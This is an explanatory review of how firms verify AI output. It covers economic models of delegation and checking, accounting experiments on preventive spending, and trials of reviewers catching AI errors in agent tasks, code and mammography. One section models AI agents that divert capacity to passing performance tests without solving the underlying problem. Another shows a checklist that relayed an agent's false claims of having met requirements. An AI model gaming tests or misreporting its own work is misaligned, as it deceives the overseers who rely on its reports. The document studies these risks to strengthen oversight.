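A firm can keep a human check on paper and still lose it if the worker who should verify the AI's output is better off not doing so. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model this worker's choice. She chooses d, the probability of giving a task to AI, and s, the effort she puts into verifying the result. If she finds an error, she does the task again herself. The chance of success and the worker's cost are

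success = (1 − d)·p_w + d·[p_a + (1 − p_a)·φ·p_w]

cost = (1 − d)·C_w + d·[C_a + C_v + (1 − p_a)·φ·C_w]

The worker succeeds with probability p_w and the AI with probability p_a. Doing the task costs C_w for the worker and C_a for the AI, and verifying costs C_v. The catch rate φ rises with the worker's effort and her checking skill, α. The model leaves out false alarms, in which a checker rejects correct work.

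The worker and the institution that employs her both gain from success and lose from failure, but the institution gains and loses more. In Huang and colleagues' main numerical example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker (a gain of 8 or a loss of 6) and 26 to the institution (a gain of 14 or a loss of 12). The institution bears only 30% of the worker's costs. The worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%, and using the AI is free. The payoffs below are for a worker whose own effort costs 2.5 units per task.

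| What the worker does | Chance of success | Worker's payoff | Institution's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task herself | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Gives it to AI and doesn't check | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Gives it to AI and checks, with skill α = 0.5 | 76% | 3.55 | 7.34 |

Unchecked delegation saves the worker 2.5 units of effort and costs her 1.4 in expected success, so she gains 1.1. The institution loses 2.6 in expected success and values the saved effort at only 0.75, so it loses 1.85. In general, unchecked delegation helps the worker and harms the institution when

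V_W · (p_w − p_a) < C_w − C_a < V_I · (p_w − p_a) / ξ

where V_W and V_I are what success rather than failure is worth to each of them, and ξ is the fraction of the worker's costs that the institution bears. Here the three terms are 1.4, 2.5 and about 8.7. The condition can't hold if the AI is both cheaper than the worker and at least as accurate. In that case, the institution also gains when the worker stops doing the task herself.

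Checking is worthwhile for this worker only if α is above about 0.18. Between 0.18 and about 0.37, she checks too lightly to make up for the AI's lower accuracy, and the institution would still prefer her to do the task herself. Above 0.37, both she and the institution gain from the AI.

The model predicts abrupt changes in behaviour. A worker with very low checking skill does the task herself as long as her effort cost is below 1.4 units. Just above that point, she gives every task to the AI and checks none of the results, and the institution's payoff drops from 7.08 to 4.9. A manager tracking her results as the task slowly became more tiresome would see no warning before the drop.

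Improving the AI can also make the institution worse off. Suppose the worker's effort costs 1 unit and her checking skill is 0.1. If the AI is right 65% of the time, she does the task herself and the institution gets 7.2. If the AI's accuracy rises to 70%, she delegates without checking, and the institution gets 6.2.

The switch is abrupt because of a simplifying assumption that each extra unit of delegation is worth the same to the worker. When Huang and colleagues add a small cost that grows with the square of d, she delegates some tasks before delegating all of them. In the example of the unskilled checker, the switch then happens gradually as the cost of her effort rises from 1.4 to 1.6. This change to the model does not remove the conflict between the worker and the institution.

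Huang and colleagues also fit the model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the experts on every condition in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with AI help, while the AI alone did so in 36.8%. With AI help, the clinician spent about a third less time per case. The figures fit the trade-off in the model, but Huang and colleagues present them as an illustration rather than a test.

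In this model, rewarding verification helps if the institution can observe the checking. With a reward worth a fifth of the cost of checking, the worker in the table starts to check at a skill of 0.14 instead of 0.18. Raising her stake in the outcome also helps. If her checking skill were only 0.05, she would go back to doing the task herself once success was worth more than 25 units to her, almost as much as it is worth to the institution.

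### Whether firms can verify too much

Self-interested firms don't necessarily spend too little on verification. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which every firm owns some AI capacity. An AI agent divides this capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing performance tests without solving the underlying problem. The agent's objective combines the firm's profit with the agent's score on the unauthorised task. Owners know this but can't directly control how the agent uses the capacity. They can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, which makes the unauthorised task less rewarding.

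If all firms verify more, their agents do more useful work, which makes human workers more productive. The firms compete for a fixed supply of labour, so wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, because it needs human labour alongside it, and the agents move some capacity back to the unauthorised task. A single firm is too small to affect wages, so its owner ignores this effect and expects a larger return from verification than owners get when they all do the same. If diversion at one firm poses no risk to the others, owners buy too much verification, and a small coordinated cut in verification would make people better off.

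The wage rise itself only moves income from owners to workers. The loss comes from the capacity that agents divert in response, which offsets only part of the benefit of verifying. With the production parameters from Pinter's illustration of multiple equilibria, if agents divert half their capacity, the wage effect would undo about 8% of the reduction in diversion that owners expected.

The answer changes if diversion endangers other firms, for example because an agent disrupts software that many of them use. Pinter assumes that total diversion raises the probability of a common loss, an event that destroys part of the whole economy's output. Each owner takes this probability as given, although the owners together determine it. Verification now has an external benefit, because it makes the common loss less likely. It also encourages agents to do useful work, since firms expect to keep more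 of their profits. These benefits may not outweigh the wage effect, so the model doesn't show whether owners verify too little. Moving a little money from AI capacity to verification does make people better off in the model, because diversion falls without reducing useful output.

Nobody has measured how large the common risk is. Pinter asked four language models, three times each, for plausible values for a hypothetical group of 10,000 software firms over one year. The models' central answers imply a 0.1% to 1.3% probability of a common loss, and the common risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to the share of capacity diverted. But two of the 36 scenarios imply probabilities of about 68% and 83%. The exercise makes the assumptions explicit but doesn't test whether they are true.

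Pinter's result applies when all firms in an economy change their verification together. A single claims office that hired three more reviewers would barely affect wages, so the wage effect gives it no reason to hire fewer.

### Whether the models need faulty accounts

All three models produce their main result without assuming faulty accounts. In Huang and colleagues' basic model, the worker knows how accurate the AI is but skips the check because checking is costly and somebody else bears most of the harm. Pinter's owners know the agent's objective, but they can verify too little because other firms share the benefit.

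In Catalini and colleagues' model of the firm's budget, external harm alone is enough to make a firm spend too little on verification. The firm minimises the cost of verification plus its share of the cost of harm. If it pays a fraction θ of the harm, it stops when another dollar of verification would save it only a dollar, at which point that extra dollar would prevent 1/θ dollars of harm in total. If it pays for none of the harm, it spends as little on verification as it can. Firms also ignore the benefit to others of the tools and lessons that their verification produces.

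This rule lets us separate the effects of poor accounts from those of external harm. In the earlier, invented example of a claims office, each missed error cost $900, of which the firm bore $400. With complete records, the firm would stop paying for checks once the last dollar spent on them prevented $2.25 of total harm. If it counted only the $150 in refunds, it would stop at $6. A firm that paid for all of the harm and recorded it fully would continue until the last dollar prevented $1 of harm. External harm therefore explains the difference between $1 and $2.25, and poor accounts explain the difference between $2.25 and $6. Poor accounts could do considerable damage, even though the models do not depend on them.

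Accounts can also create the conflict that Huang and colleagues describe. A department head is in much the same position as their worker if her superiors judge her only on her own budget, or if she earns a bonus for cutting costs, as in the multitask model.

False confidence in AI checkers, by contrast, does require bad information. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, an article for MIT's business school, Murray quotes Catalini as saying, "If we do not invest in verification, we're accumulating hidden risk." A firm that mistakes its measured share of verified work for the true share may dismiss reviewers it would otherwise have kept. Better cost accounting would not correct this mistake, because the wrong number is the AI checker's catch rate, which financial accounts don't contain. The firm would need people to re-examine a sample of the work that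 the checker had passed.

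## Accounting experiments on how managers judge preventive spending

Most of the economic models assume that decision-makers know what a check is worth. Since the 1970s, accounting researchers have tested experimentally whether people can learn such values from accounts. They typically give all participants the same facts, vary how the accounts present them, and compare the resulting judgements. These experiments test the second link in the chain from accounting to excessive cuts, which is that managers act on what the accounts record.

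### Expense or investment

Accountants who treat spending as an expense subtract all of it from profit in the period when it occurs. If they capitalise it instead, they record an asset and spread the cost over the periods expected to benefit. In *Why does fixation persist?*, Luft and Shields (2001) tested whether this choice affects how well people learn what the spending achieves.

The spending was on intangibles, a category that includes research and training, which produce no physical asset but can raise later profits. Participants studied data on this spending and on profits, then used what they had learned to predict future profits. Some participants saw the spending expensed in the accounts, and others saw it capitalised.

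Participants predicted profits significantly less accurately when the accounts expensed the spending. They also made less consistent predictions, agreed less with each other, and had less insight into how they made their predictions.

The average and spread of their predictions matched actual profits, so they weren't too pessimistic or optimistic overall, but they distinguished poorly between cases with high and low profits. Misjudging the size of an effect could reverse a decision about reviewers. In the version of the invented claims office with higher hidden costs, dismissing the reviewers left the firm $110,000 worse off. A manager who recognised only half of the $910,000 cost of the extra errors would have expected a gain of $345,000.

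Luft and Shields ruled out two simple explanations. Participants did not believe that an expense, by definition, has no effect on later profits. Asked before the experiment, they said they expected the spending to affect future profits even when it was expensed. They also had the data they needed to work out the effect.

Luft and Shields conclude that the accounting treatment affected how well participants learned. Those who saw the spending expensed knew that it affected later profits, but they were worse at learning by how much. The reason may be that people look hardest where they expect to find something. Recording the spending as an asset may direct their attention to later profits, while recording it as an expense suggests that the cost belongs to the current period. The result gives less reason to expect that experience will teach managers to correct for their accounts.

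The experiment also helps separate accounting from the other explanations for excessive cuts. Both groups were learning about an effect on later profits, so delay alone, as in the capability trap, can't explain the difference between them. Participants predicted profits rather than running a department, so they had no budget to protect.

A reviewer's wages are normally an expense, whereas a firm can often record software it buys or builds as an asset. If the result carried over, managers would learn the benefits of the software more accurately than those of the reviewers it replaced. But nobody in the experiment had to compare the two. The experiment also concerned intangibles, which affect future profits. Reviewers find errors that have already happened, so they affect the number of errors at once, and managers may learn that effect more easily.

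Professionals can also be swayed by accounting labels. Jackson (2016), in *The Impact of IFRS Goodwill Reporting on Financial Analysts’ Equity Valuation Judgments*, summarises an experiment in which 40 European analysts valued the telecoms company Ericsson after it took over a fictitious firm. Under time pressure, they valued Ericsson more highly when the accounts assigned the takeover premium to goodwill, which a company doesn't write off year by year, than when the premium went to assets that are written off that way. In an earlier experiment, described in *Data Fixation*, Dennis Murray fully explained the effect of an accounting change to participants. Both naive and knowledgeable participants still often behaved as if fixated on the reported numbers.

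### Costs that never reach the books

An opportunity cost is the benefit someone gives up by choosing one option over another. A shopkeeper who owns her building pays no rent, but she gives up the rent a tenant would have paid. Her accounts leave out this lost rent, just as a claims office's accounts leave out prevented errors.

Training in accounting can make people more likely to ignore opportunity costs. For *The Effects of Accounting Knowledge and Context*, the dissertation behind her 1998 article, Vera-Muñoz asked 34 graduate business students and 46 graduate accounting students to recommend how to use some resources. Some faced a business decision, and others a personal decision of the same structure and difficulty. In the business version, participants with more accounting knowledge ignored more opportunity costs. Those with high accounting knowledge also ignored more of them in the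 business version than in the personal one, so a general weakness at the task doesn't explain the result.

Vera-Muñoz's explanation is that people understand a new problem through knowledge they already have. Accounting courses teach students to think of a business in terms of its past transactions, which don't include forgone benefits. A business problem is more likely than a personal one to bring this framework to mind.

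Nassirzadeh and Torabi Farsani (2009), in *The effect of accounting knowledge on the use of opportunity costs*, repeated the design with accounting and business management students at an Iranian university. The accounting students again ignored more opportunity costs in the business decision, and the two groups did not differ significantly in the personal one. The two groups had scored about the same on questions about the concept of opportunity cost, so the accounting students understood the idea but didn't apply it.

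Practising accountants also overlook opportunity costs, though the right experience reduces the problem. Vera-Muñoz, Kinney and Bonner (2001), in *The Effects of Domain Experience and Task Presentation Format*, gave 110 accountants a case about a client whose shop was in a condemned shopping mall. She wanted to know whether to leave at the end of that year or a year later. A complete answer included six opportunity costs of waiting. For example, she could sublet the space for $144,000 a year for two years if she left at the earlier date, but for only $80,000 in total if she waited. The accountants found an average of 2.65 of the six costs, although they answered an average of 5.11 out of six questions correctly on a separate test of the concept.

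Part of the difficulty came from the format of the information. Vera-Muñoz and colleagues gave some accountants an income statement, which reports profit, and others a cash-flow statement, which reports money received and paid. Participants could have converted either statement into the other. Of the 53 who received the income statement, 27 based their analysis on future earnings instead of future cash, compared with 7 of the 57 who received the cash-flow statement. The income-statement group found an average of 2.25 opportunity costs, compared with 3.04 for the cash-flow group. Because the statements were assigned at random, this difference is good evidence that the format mattered.

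Experience in management accounting, such as budgeting and forecasting inside a company, also helped, but only among those who analysed cash. The table gives the average number of opportunity costs found.

| Analysis chosen | Under five years in management accounting | Five years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Future earnings | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| Future cash flow | 2.82 | 3.61 |

Experience in public accounting, mostly auditing, made people who had received the income statement more likely to choose the cash-flow analysis, but did not help them find more costs once they had chosen it. The evidence on experience is weaker than the evidence on format because, as Vera-Muñoz and colleagues acknowledge, employers may promote more capable people. Only 13% of the certified accountants who received the case by post completed it, so those who did may not be typical.

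A manager deciding about reviewers would usually start from a departmental expense report, which resembles the income statement more than the cash-flow statement. The accountants' results suggest that she would do better to compare the whole firm's future payments and receipts with and without the reviewers. She could still miss a good deal, since the experienced management accountants who chose the right analysis overlooked more than two of the six costs on average, although the case contained all the information they needed.

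Giving decision-makers the missing figure may help. Neumann and Friedman (1978) replicated an earlier experiment on choosing between two investment projects and, according to Nassirzadeh and Torabi Farsani, found that people were reluctant to use opportunity costs when they had no clear, explicit amounts. Someone still has to estimate the amount, which is much harder for a prevented error than looking up a market rent.

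### When the measure becomes the goal

Managers can also engage in surrogation, which means acting as though a performance measure were the goal it stands for. *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019) gives the example of a company that uses survey scores to track customer satisfaction. Its managers may come to treat a high score, rather than satisfied customers, as the aim.

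In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) report two experiments on how pay affects surrogation. It was most common when managers' pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal, and less common when their pay depended on several measures of the same goal.

In the multitask model, a manager knows that cutting costs isn't the same as serving the firm but follows her bonus anyway. A manager who surrogates stops noticing the difference. If her pay depends on the cost per claim, she may start to think that a cheap claim is a well-handled one, and dismiss the reviewers without feeling any conflict. A new bonus formula might change the first manager's behaviour at once, but the manager who surrogates might also need a reminder of what the old measure left out.

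In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), the same three researchers found that managers surrogated less when they chose the strategy themselves, but not when they only deliberated about it. A department head who only attends a meeting about service quality may therefore remain as attached to her cost figures as before.

The experiments concern measures of strategy, so applying their results to a cost report requires some extrapolation. Surrogation could also keep a useless check in place. If an office reports the percentage of claims that a person has reviewed, its managers may come to treat that percentage as if it were accuracy and keep paying for a nominal review.

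### Experiments on layoffs

The experiments closest to a decision about reviewers come from human resource accounting, which tries to put a monetary value on a company's staff, for example by estimating the cost of replacing them. *Human Resource Accounting in Recessionary Times* (1992) argued that layoffs look attractive under financial accounting because it treats all employees as expenses, so managers may lay off valuable people along with unproductive ones. If so, adding employees' value to the accounts should change who loses their job.

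*The evaluation of two models of Human Resource Accounting* reviews four experiments on whether human resource accounting figures affect decisions. In one, published by Tomassini in 1977, 52 accounting students considered a layoff. Some had only conventional accounts, and others also had estimates of human resource costs. Tomassini tentatively concluded that the estimates led the students to consider different strategies. Ogan (1988), in *Assessing The Impact Of Human Resource Accounting Information On Managerial Decisions*, partly replicated this work with managers and found that the information changed their layoff decisions and made them more confident.

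Money may influence decisions more than other numbers do. In a 1980 experiment by Harrell and Klick, 166 senior US Air Force colonels judged whether captains deserved promotion. Some cases gave the number of months it would take to replace the captain, and others gave the cost in dollars. The colonels made different decisions with the two measures and focused more on the dollar figures. Telling managers that missed errors cost the firm $910,000 might therefore influence them more than telling them that 1,400 errors were missed.

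These experiments offer some support for the fourth link in the chain, that decisions change when an organisation records what it had left out. But the changed decisions were not necessarily better, and Ogan's managers could have become more confident without becoming more accurate. The figures also covered the value or cost of employees, not the harm done by the errors those employees would have caught.

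*The evaluation of two models of Human Resource Accounting* also objects that, in all four experiments, the researchers calculated the figures themselves and presented them to people who had never seen anything similar. Participants may have responded to the novelty of the figures rather than to what the figures measured, and Tomassini suspected that some of his students doubted their accuracy. The review concludes that the four experiments do not provide overwhelming evidence that such data significantly alter managers' decisions.

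Using students as participants is a particular weakness in experiments about layoffs. Boudreau (1991), in *The Effect of Framing on Layoff Decisions*, asked 76 personnel executives and about 180 undergraduates to choose between two programmes for a unit facing 600 job losses. One programme was certain to save 200 jobs, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Half the descriptions presented the outcomes as jobs saved and half presented the same outcomes as jobs lost. The students showed the usual framing effect, choosing more cautiously when they read about jobs saved, but the wording influenced the executives significantly less. Several executives said they preferred the certain option because knowing the number of losses in advance helped them plan and support the people leaving.

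Experienced managers may thus weigh considerations in a staffing decision that protect them from misleading presentation, so the form of the accounts might influence them less than it influences students. It might still have some influence, since the practising accountants and the analysts were also professionals and responded to how the accounts presented the facts.

Replications of Luft and Shields's experiment are hard to find, as are experiments, even from 2025 and 2026, that vary the accounts and then ask managers whether to automate a reviewer's job. Such an experiment could give two groups of managers the same records of a claims office's refunds, complaints and lost customers. The first group would see the reviewers' pay as a departmental expense, and the second would see it beside the losses that the reviewers prevent. If both groups dismissed the reviewers equally often, the form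 of the accounts would be an unlikely cause. If the first group dismissed them more often, the experimenters could check the managers' forecasts of future errors to see whether the accounts had changed what the managers believed or only what they focused on when deciding.

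## Trials of what human reviewers catch

Whether a manager was wrong to dismiss a team of reviewers depends largely on the share of errors the team caught, which financial accounts leave out. Measuring that share requires knowing which pieces of work are wrong and seeing which of them the reviewers find. Researchers have recently done this with people checking the work of AI agents and with radiologists reading mammograms.

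### Small errors in plausible work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each. All the participants worked for a large technology firm and had some experience with AI agents. They supervised or checked Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and lists its steps as it goes.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once: putting a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online basket, listing all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and working out what a family of four would save with annual aquarium passes. They could change the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again. The result was still wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth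 price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the right answer.

One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes but decided that five was probably good enough. A catch rate should count errors that matter to the person using the work, and people disagree about which errors matter.

The researchers next tried replacing the long list of steps with a summary. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged finished answers, two thirds of which were wrong. They caught 39% of the wrong answers when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's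 process looked reasonable. Accepting AI output that one should have rejected is called overreliance, and the flowchart may have encouraged it by showing a sensible plan without the detail of the step that went wrong.

The last study compared the original display with an improved checklist linked to the agent's full record. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each display, half of them wrong. Correct judgements rose from 35 of 48 (72.9%) to 37 of 48 (77.1%). The published averages imply that this gain came entirely from participants rejecting two fewer right answers. Participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the catch rate stayed at 54%.

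Participants who recognised a wrong answer took less time with the new display, averaging 230 seconds compared with 271 before. But those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. These estimates are rough because the study was small. Participants could also use the browser to do the task themselves, which may have narrowed the difference between the displays.

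The checklist's design may explain part of the false confidence. The researchers based it on the agent's own account of its work, so if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick. The reviewer then saw the agent's mistake presented as evidence, which is one way a producer and a checker come to share an error.

### Silent defects in code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to complete with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic test in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning it passed the test but broke one of the task's requirements. The instructions warned participants that the test covered only basic functions.

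Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases they got wrong, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the compulsory test, but much of this extra checking could not have exposed the defect.

| How far the participant got | Cases |
|---|---|
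| Ran only the compulsory test | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect, but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but failed to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not reveal it.

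Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although some of the difference was presumably time spent on repair rather than checking. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%.

Participants fixed 28% of defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had performed. Everyone received this feedback, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Participants targeted their checks better but did not check more often, and their confidence barely changed.

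Attention may also fade quickly when the AI does well. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six participants faced the second situation, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, reviewers will be least alert when the AI is usually right, which is also when a firm is most likely to have given it the work.

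The 39% figure is specific to these defects. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. A third of the tasks contained a planted silent defect, which is probably far more than most reviewers encounter. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that a serious one would have deserved more checking.

A manager who doesn't trust the accounts might ask the reviewers whether their work is useful. The confidence ratings suggest that reviewers could sincerely say yes while missing most of the errors, which would lead the manager to keep weak checks. Incomplete accounts encourage the opposite mistake of removing effective checks.

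### Review burden

A firm can also reduce the cost of checking by giving reviewers less to read. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) defines the review burden as the share of an AI tool's output that a person must inspect to keep the remaining errors within a set limit, here 1% of items. The reviewer starts with the items the tool is least confident about and stops once the rest are safe enough to accept.

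The amount of review needed depends on how many errors there are and whether the tool's confidence scores separate them from correct items. Suppose a tool fills in 1,000 fields and gets 50 wrong, and the firm will tolerate 10 errors. If all 50 are among the 200 fields with the lowest confidence, the reviewer can stop after at most 200. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, the reviewer has to read about 800 fields to find 40 errors. The tool is 95% accurate in both cases, but the second requires about four times as much review.

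Ahuja tested four language models, each in three set-ups, on six kinds of document work done in financial firms, such as extracting fees from fund documents and checking names against a reference list. Ahuja chose the confidence cut-off using half of the cases and applied it to the other half to avoid judging with hindsight.

| Set-up | Accuracy | Review burden | Errors stayed within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
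| Does the task and nothing else | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 configurations |
| Cites its sources and states its confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 |
| Does the same, then rechecks its own output | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 |

The plain set-up was slightly more accurate than the others but had twice the burden, because it gave the reviewer no reason to skip anything. Asking the tool to recheck itself cut the burden a little further, but took almost twice as long as the second set-up and left too many errors slightly more often. On summaries of long documents, stated confidence barely separated right from wrong, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

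These burdens were calculated from the models' confidence ratings, without human reviewers, on the generous assumption that every item a person inspects is correct afterwards. In the example with 50 errors, reviewers who read all 1,000 fields but caught only 39% of the errors would miss about 30, three times the limit.

A tool with a burden of 100% can still be useful. Ahuja argues that full review can save money when checking an answer costs much less than producing it. Finding twelve terms in a fund document might take a person ten minutes, while comparing the tool's twelve answers with the passages it cites might take two, so the firm saves eight minutes even though someone checks every answer. In Ahuja's tests, the models also made no errors in this kind of extraction, so reviewers would have little to correct.

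Judgement-heavy work takes longer to check because the checker has to repeat most of the reasoning. Suppose classifying a client under financial rules takes an hour and properly checking a classification takes 50 minutes. If 11% of the tool's classifications are wrong, as in Ahuja's classification task, and each takes an hour to redo, checking and correction average almost 57 minutes per client. The software could easily cost more than the roughly three minutes saved are worth. Ahuja did not time any reviewers, so the point at which such a tool stops saving money in a real office remains to be measured.

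Reviewers doing such work are tempted to skim, which cuts costs by reducing the check to a formality. A successful pilot makes skimming easier to justify. In Ahuja's tests, 57 of 72 configurations got everything right on one document in one run, but only 32 met the standards for accuracy, consistency, sourcing and useful confidence ratings across repeated runs.

### Equal accuracy, unequal review

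Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, show how much the confidence signal can matter when two systems are almost equally accurate. They tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence rating. Cases below a confidence cut-off went to a human reviewer, and the rest went through unchecked. The accuracy of the whole arrangement is

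R = c·a + (1 − c)·h

where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the system's accuracy on those cases, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. For each system, the researchers picked the cut-off on half of the cases, aiming for the least review that would meet a target of 76%. They then tested it on the other half, and passed it only if the data supported at least 76% accuracy with 95% confidence.

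| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to a person | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy on the cases accepted unreviewed | 78% | 84% |
| Estimated accuracy of the whole arrangement | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Reviewer accuracy needed to pass | 80.5% | 67.7% |

The accuracy on accepted cases can be calculated from the formula and the other published figures. Claude Sonnet 5's confidence ratings were better at identifying its doubtful verdicts, so its reviewers spent their time on cases that needed them. GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review to meet the same target. A cost-centre report would charge the extra reviewers to the review team, even though GPT-5.4's poorer confidence ratings made them necessary.

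Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers get 90% of their cases right (h = 90%), but did not have anyone do the reviews. If reviewers got only 75% right, the arrangement with GPT-5.4 would fail the test and the one with Claude Sonnet 5 would pass. The assumption also means that no cut-off in the study could bring overall accuracy above 90%, because sending more cases to reviewers can't raise it above their own accuracy.

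### Replacing the second radiologist

Many organisations respond to weak reviewers by adding another one. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite both the programming and the patient-record studies in discussing the limits of human oversight, and give a formula for two checks in a row:

chance that both miss = Pr(M₁) · Pr(M₂ | M₁)

Here Pr(M₁) is the chance that the first check misses an error, and Pr(M₂ | M₁) is the chance that the second misses it given that the first did. If each reader misses 30% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss 9%. If the second reader instead misses 80% of the errors that got past the first, both miss 24%, so paying a second reader only reduces missed errors from 30% to 24%.

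The MASAI trial tested whether software can take over much of a second reader's work in breast screening. In Sweden's standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this procedure or screening supported by AI. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the software scored each mammogram for cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

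An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for these cancers. The workload figures come from an earlier analysis by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, and the detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

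| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group, or about 1.2 per woman instead of 2.1. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those plus the interval cancers. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the screening cleared. Higher sensitivity with unchanged specificity means that screening in the AI group detected more cancers without raising more false alarms.

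The 12% fall in interval cancers was not statistically significant, but the difference in sensitivity was. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse, allowing up to 20% more interval cancers. The data were consistent with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed.

Per 1,000 women, AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. The expert panel considers it likely that finding them early still helped the women, because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But some might never have caused harm, and finding those would be no benefit.

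The trial also doesn't show that one unaided radiologist is as good as two. The software both selected the mammograms for a second reading and helped radiologists read them, so the trial can't separate the effect of removing the second reader from the effect of helping the first. Gommers says in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* that the results don't support replacing health professionals, since at least one radiologist still reads every scan. The researchers have yet to establish cost-effectiveness. According to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the gains depend on the AI tool and how a programme uses it, so other screening programmes might get different results.

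### Why medicine could test the removal of a check

Most missed cancers eventually grow enough to bring the woman to a doctor. The diagnosis is recorded with her name and the date, so researchers can trace it to a particular screening and one arm of the trial. Some interval cancers, meaning those diagnosed between screenings, appear only after the last screening and are not a radiologist's mistake. Random assignment should spread these evenly between the two groups, so they don't bias the comparison.

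The trial enrolled its last participants in December 2022, but the journal didn't publish the interval-cancer results until January 2026. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which also served as a safety check, had shown the workload saving much earlier. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that analysis found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance but enough to suggest that detection hadn't declined.

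MASAI's researchers decided in advance to wait for the later figure on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, and they knew where to find it. When a claims office underpays a customer who never complains, no later record reveals the mistake in the way an interval cancer can reveal a missed tumour. The office would have to create that record itself, for example by randomly sending claims to review or straight to payment, then paying experts to re-examine a sample from each group. The experts would be expensive, but the office would need them only for the trial.

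Even experts can make the same error they are looking for. In Ahuja's study, one of the answer keys was wrong, so for a time two models were marked wrong when they were right, and a third looked perfect because it made the same error. The data had passed every automatic check, and the mistake was found only because a result looked implausible.

### When to remove a weak check and when to redesign it

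A low catch rate justifies removing a check only if the errors it catches would have cost less than the check does, and no affordable change would reverse that. In the invented claims office, with customers' losses included, reviewers were worth their wages if they caught at least about 44% of the errors. That threshold lies between the 39% catch rate in the programming study and the 51% that participants reached after a few minutes of feedback. Programmers' rates may not apply to claims reviewers, but trying similar feedback would be much cheaper than dismissing the team and hiring it back.

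The number of errors reviewers find is not enough to decide whether to keep a check. Reviewers who send back almost nothing may be missing the errors, or the work may be nearly perfect, as it was in Ahuja's field extraction. If the work is nearly perfect, the team can drop the check or review only a sample, however skilled the reviewers are. Planting errors can help distinguish the two cases, if the planted errors resemble those the system makes.

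*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that before AI, Germany's screening programme detected only about 70% to 72% of cancers, despite double reading. Dropping the check would have made no sense, because each cancer found matters so much, and the missed cancers were a reason to look for a better method. MASAI's researchers replaced most of the second readings with AI and kept two radiologists for the riskiest scans.

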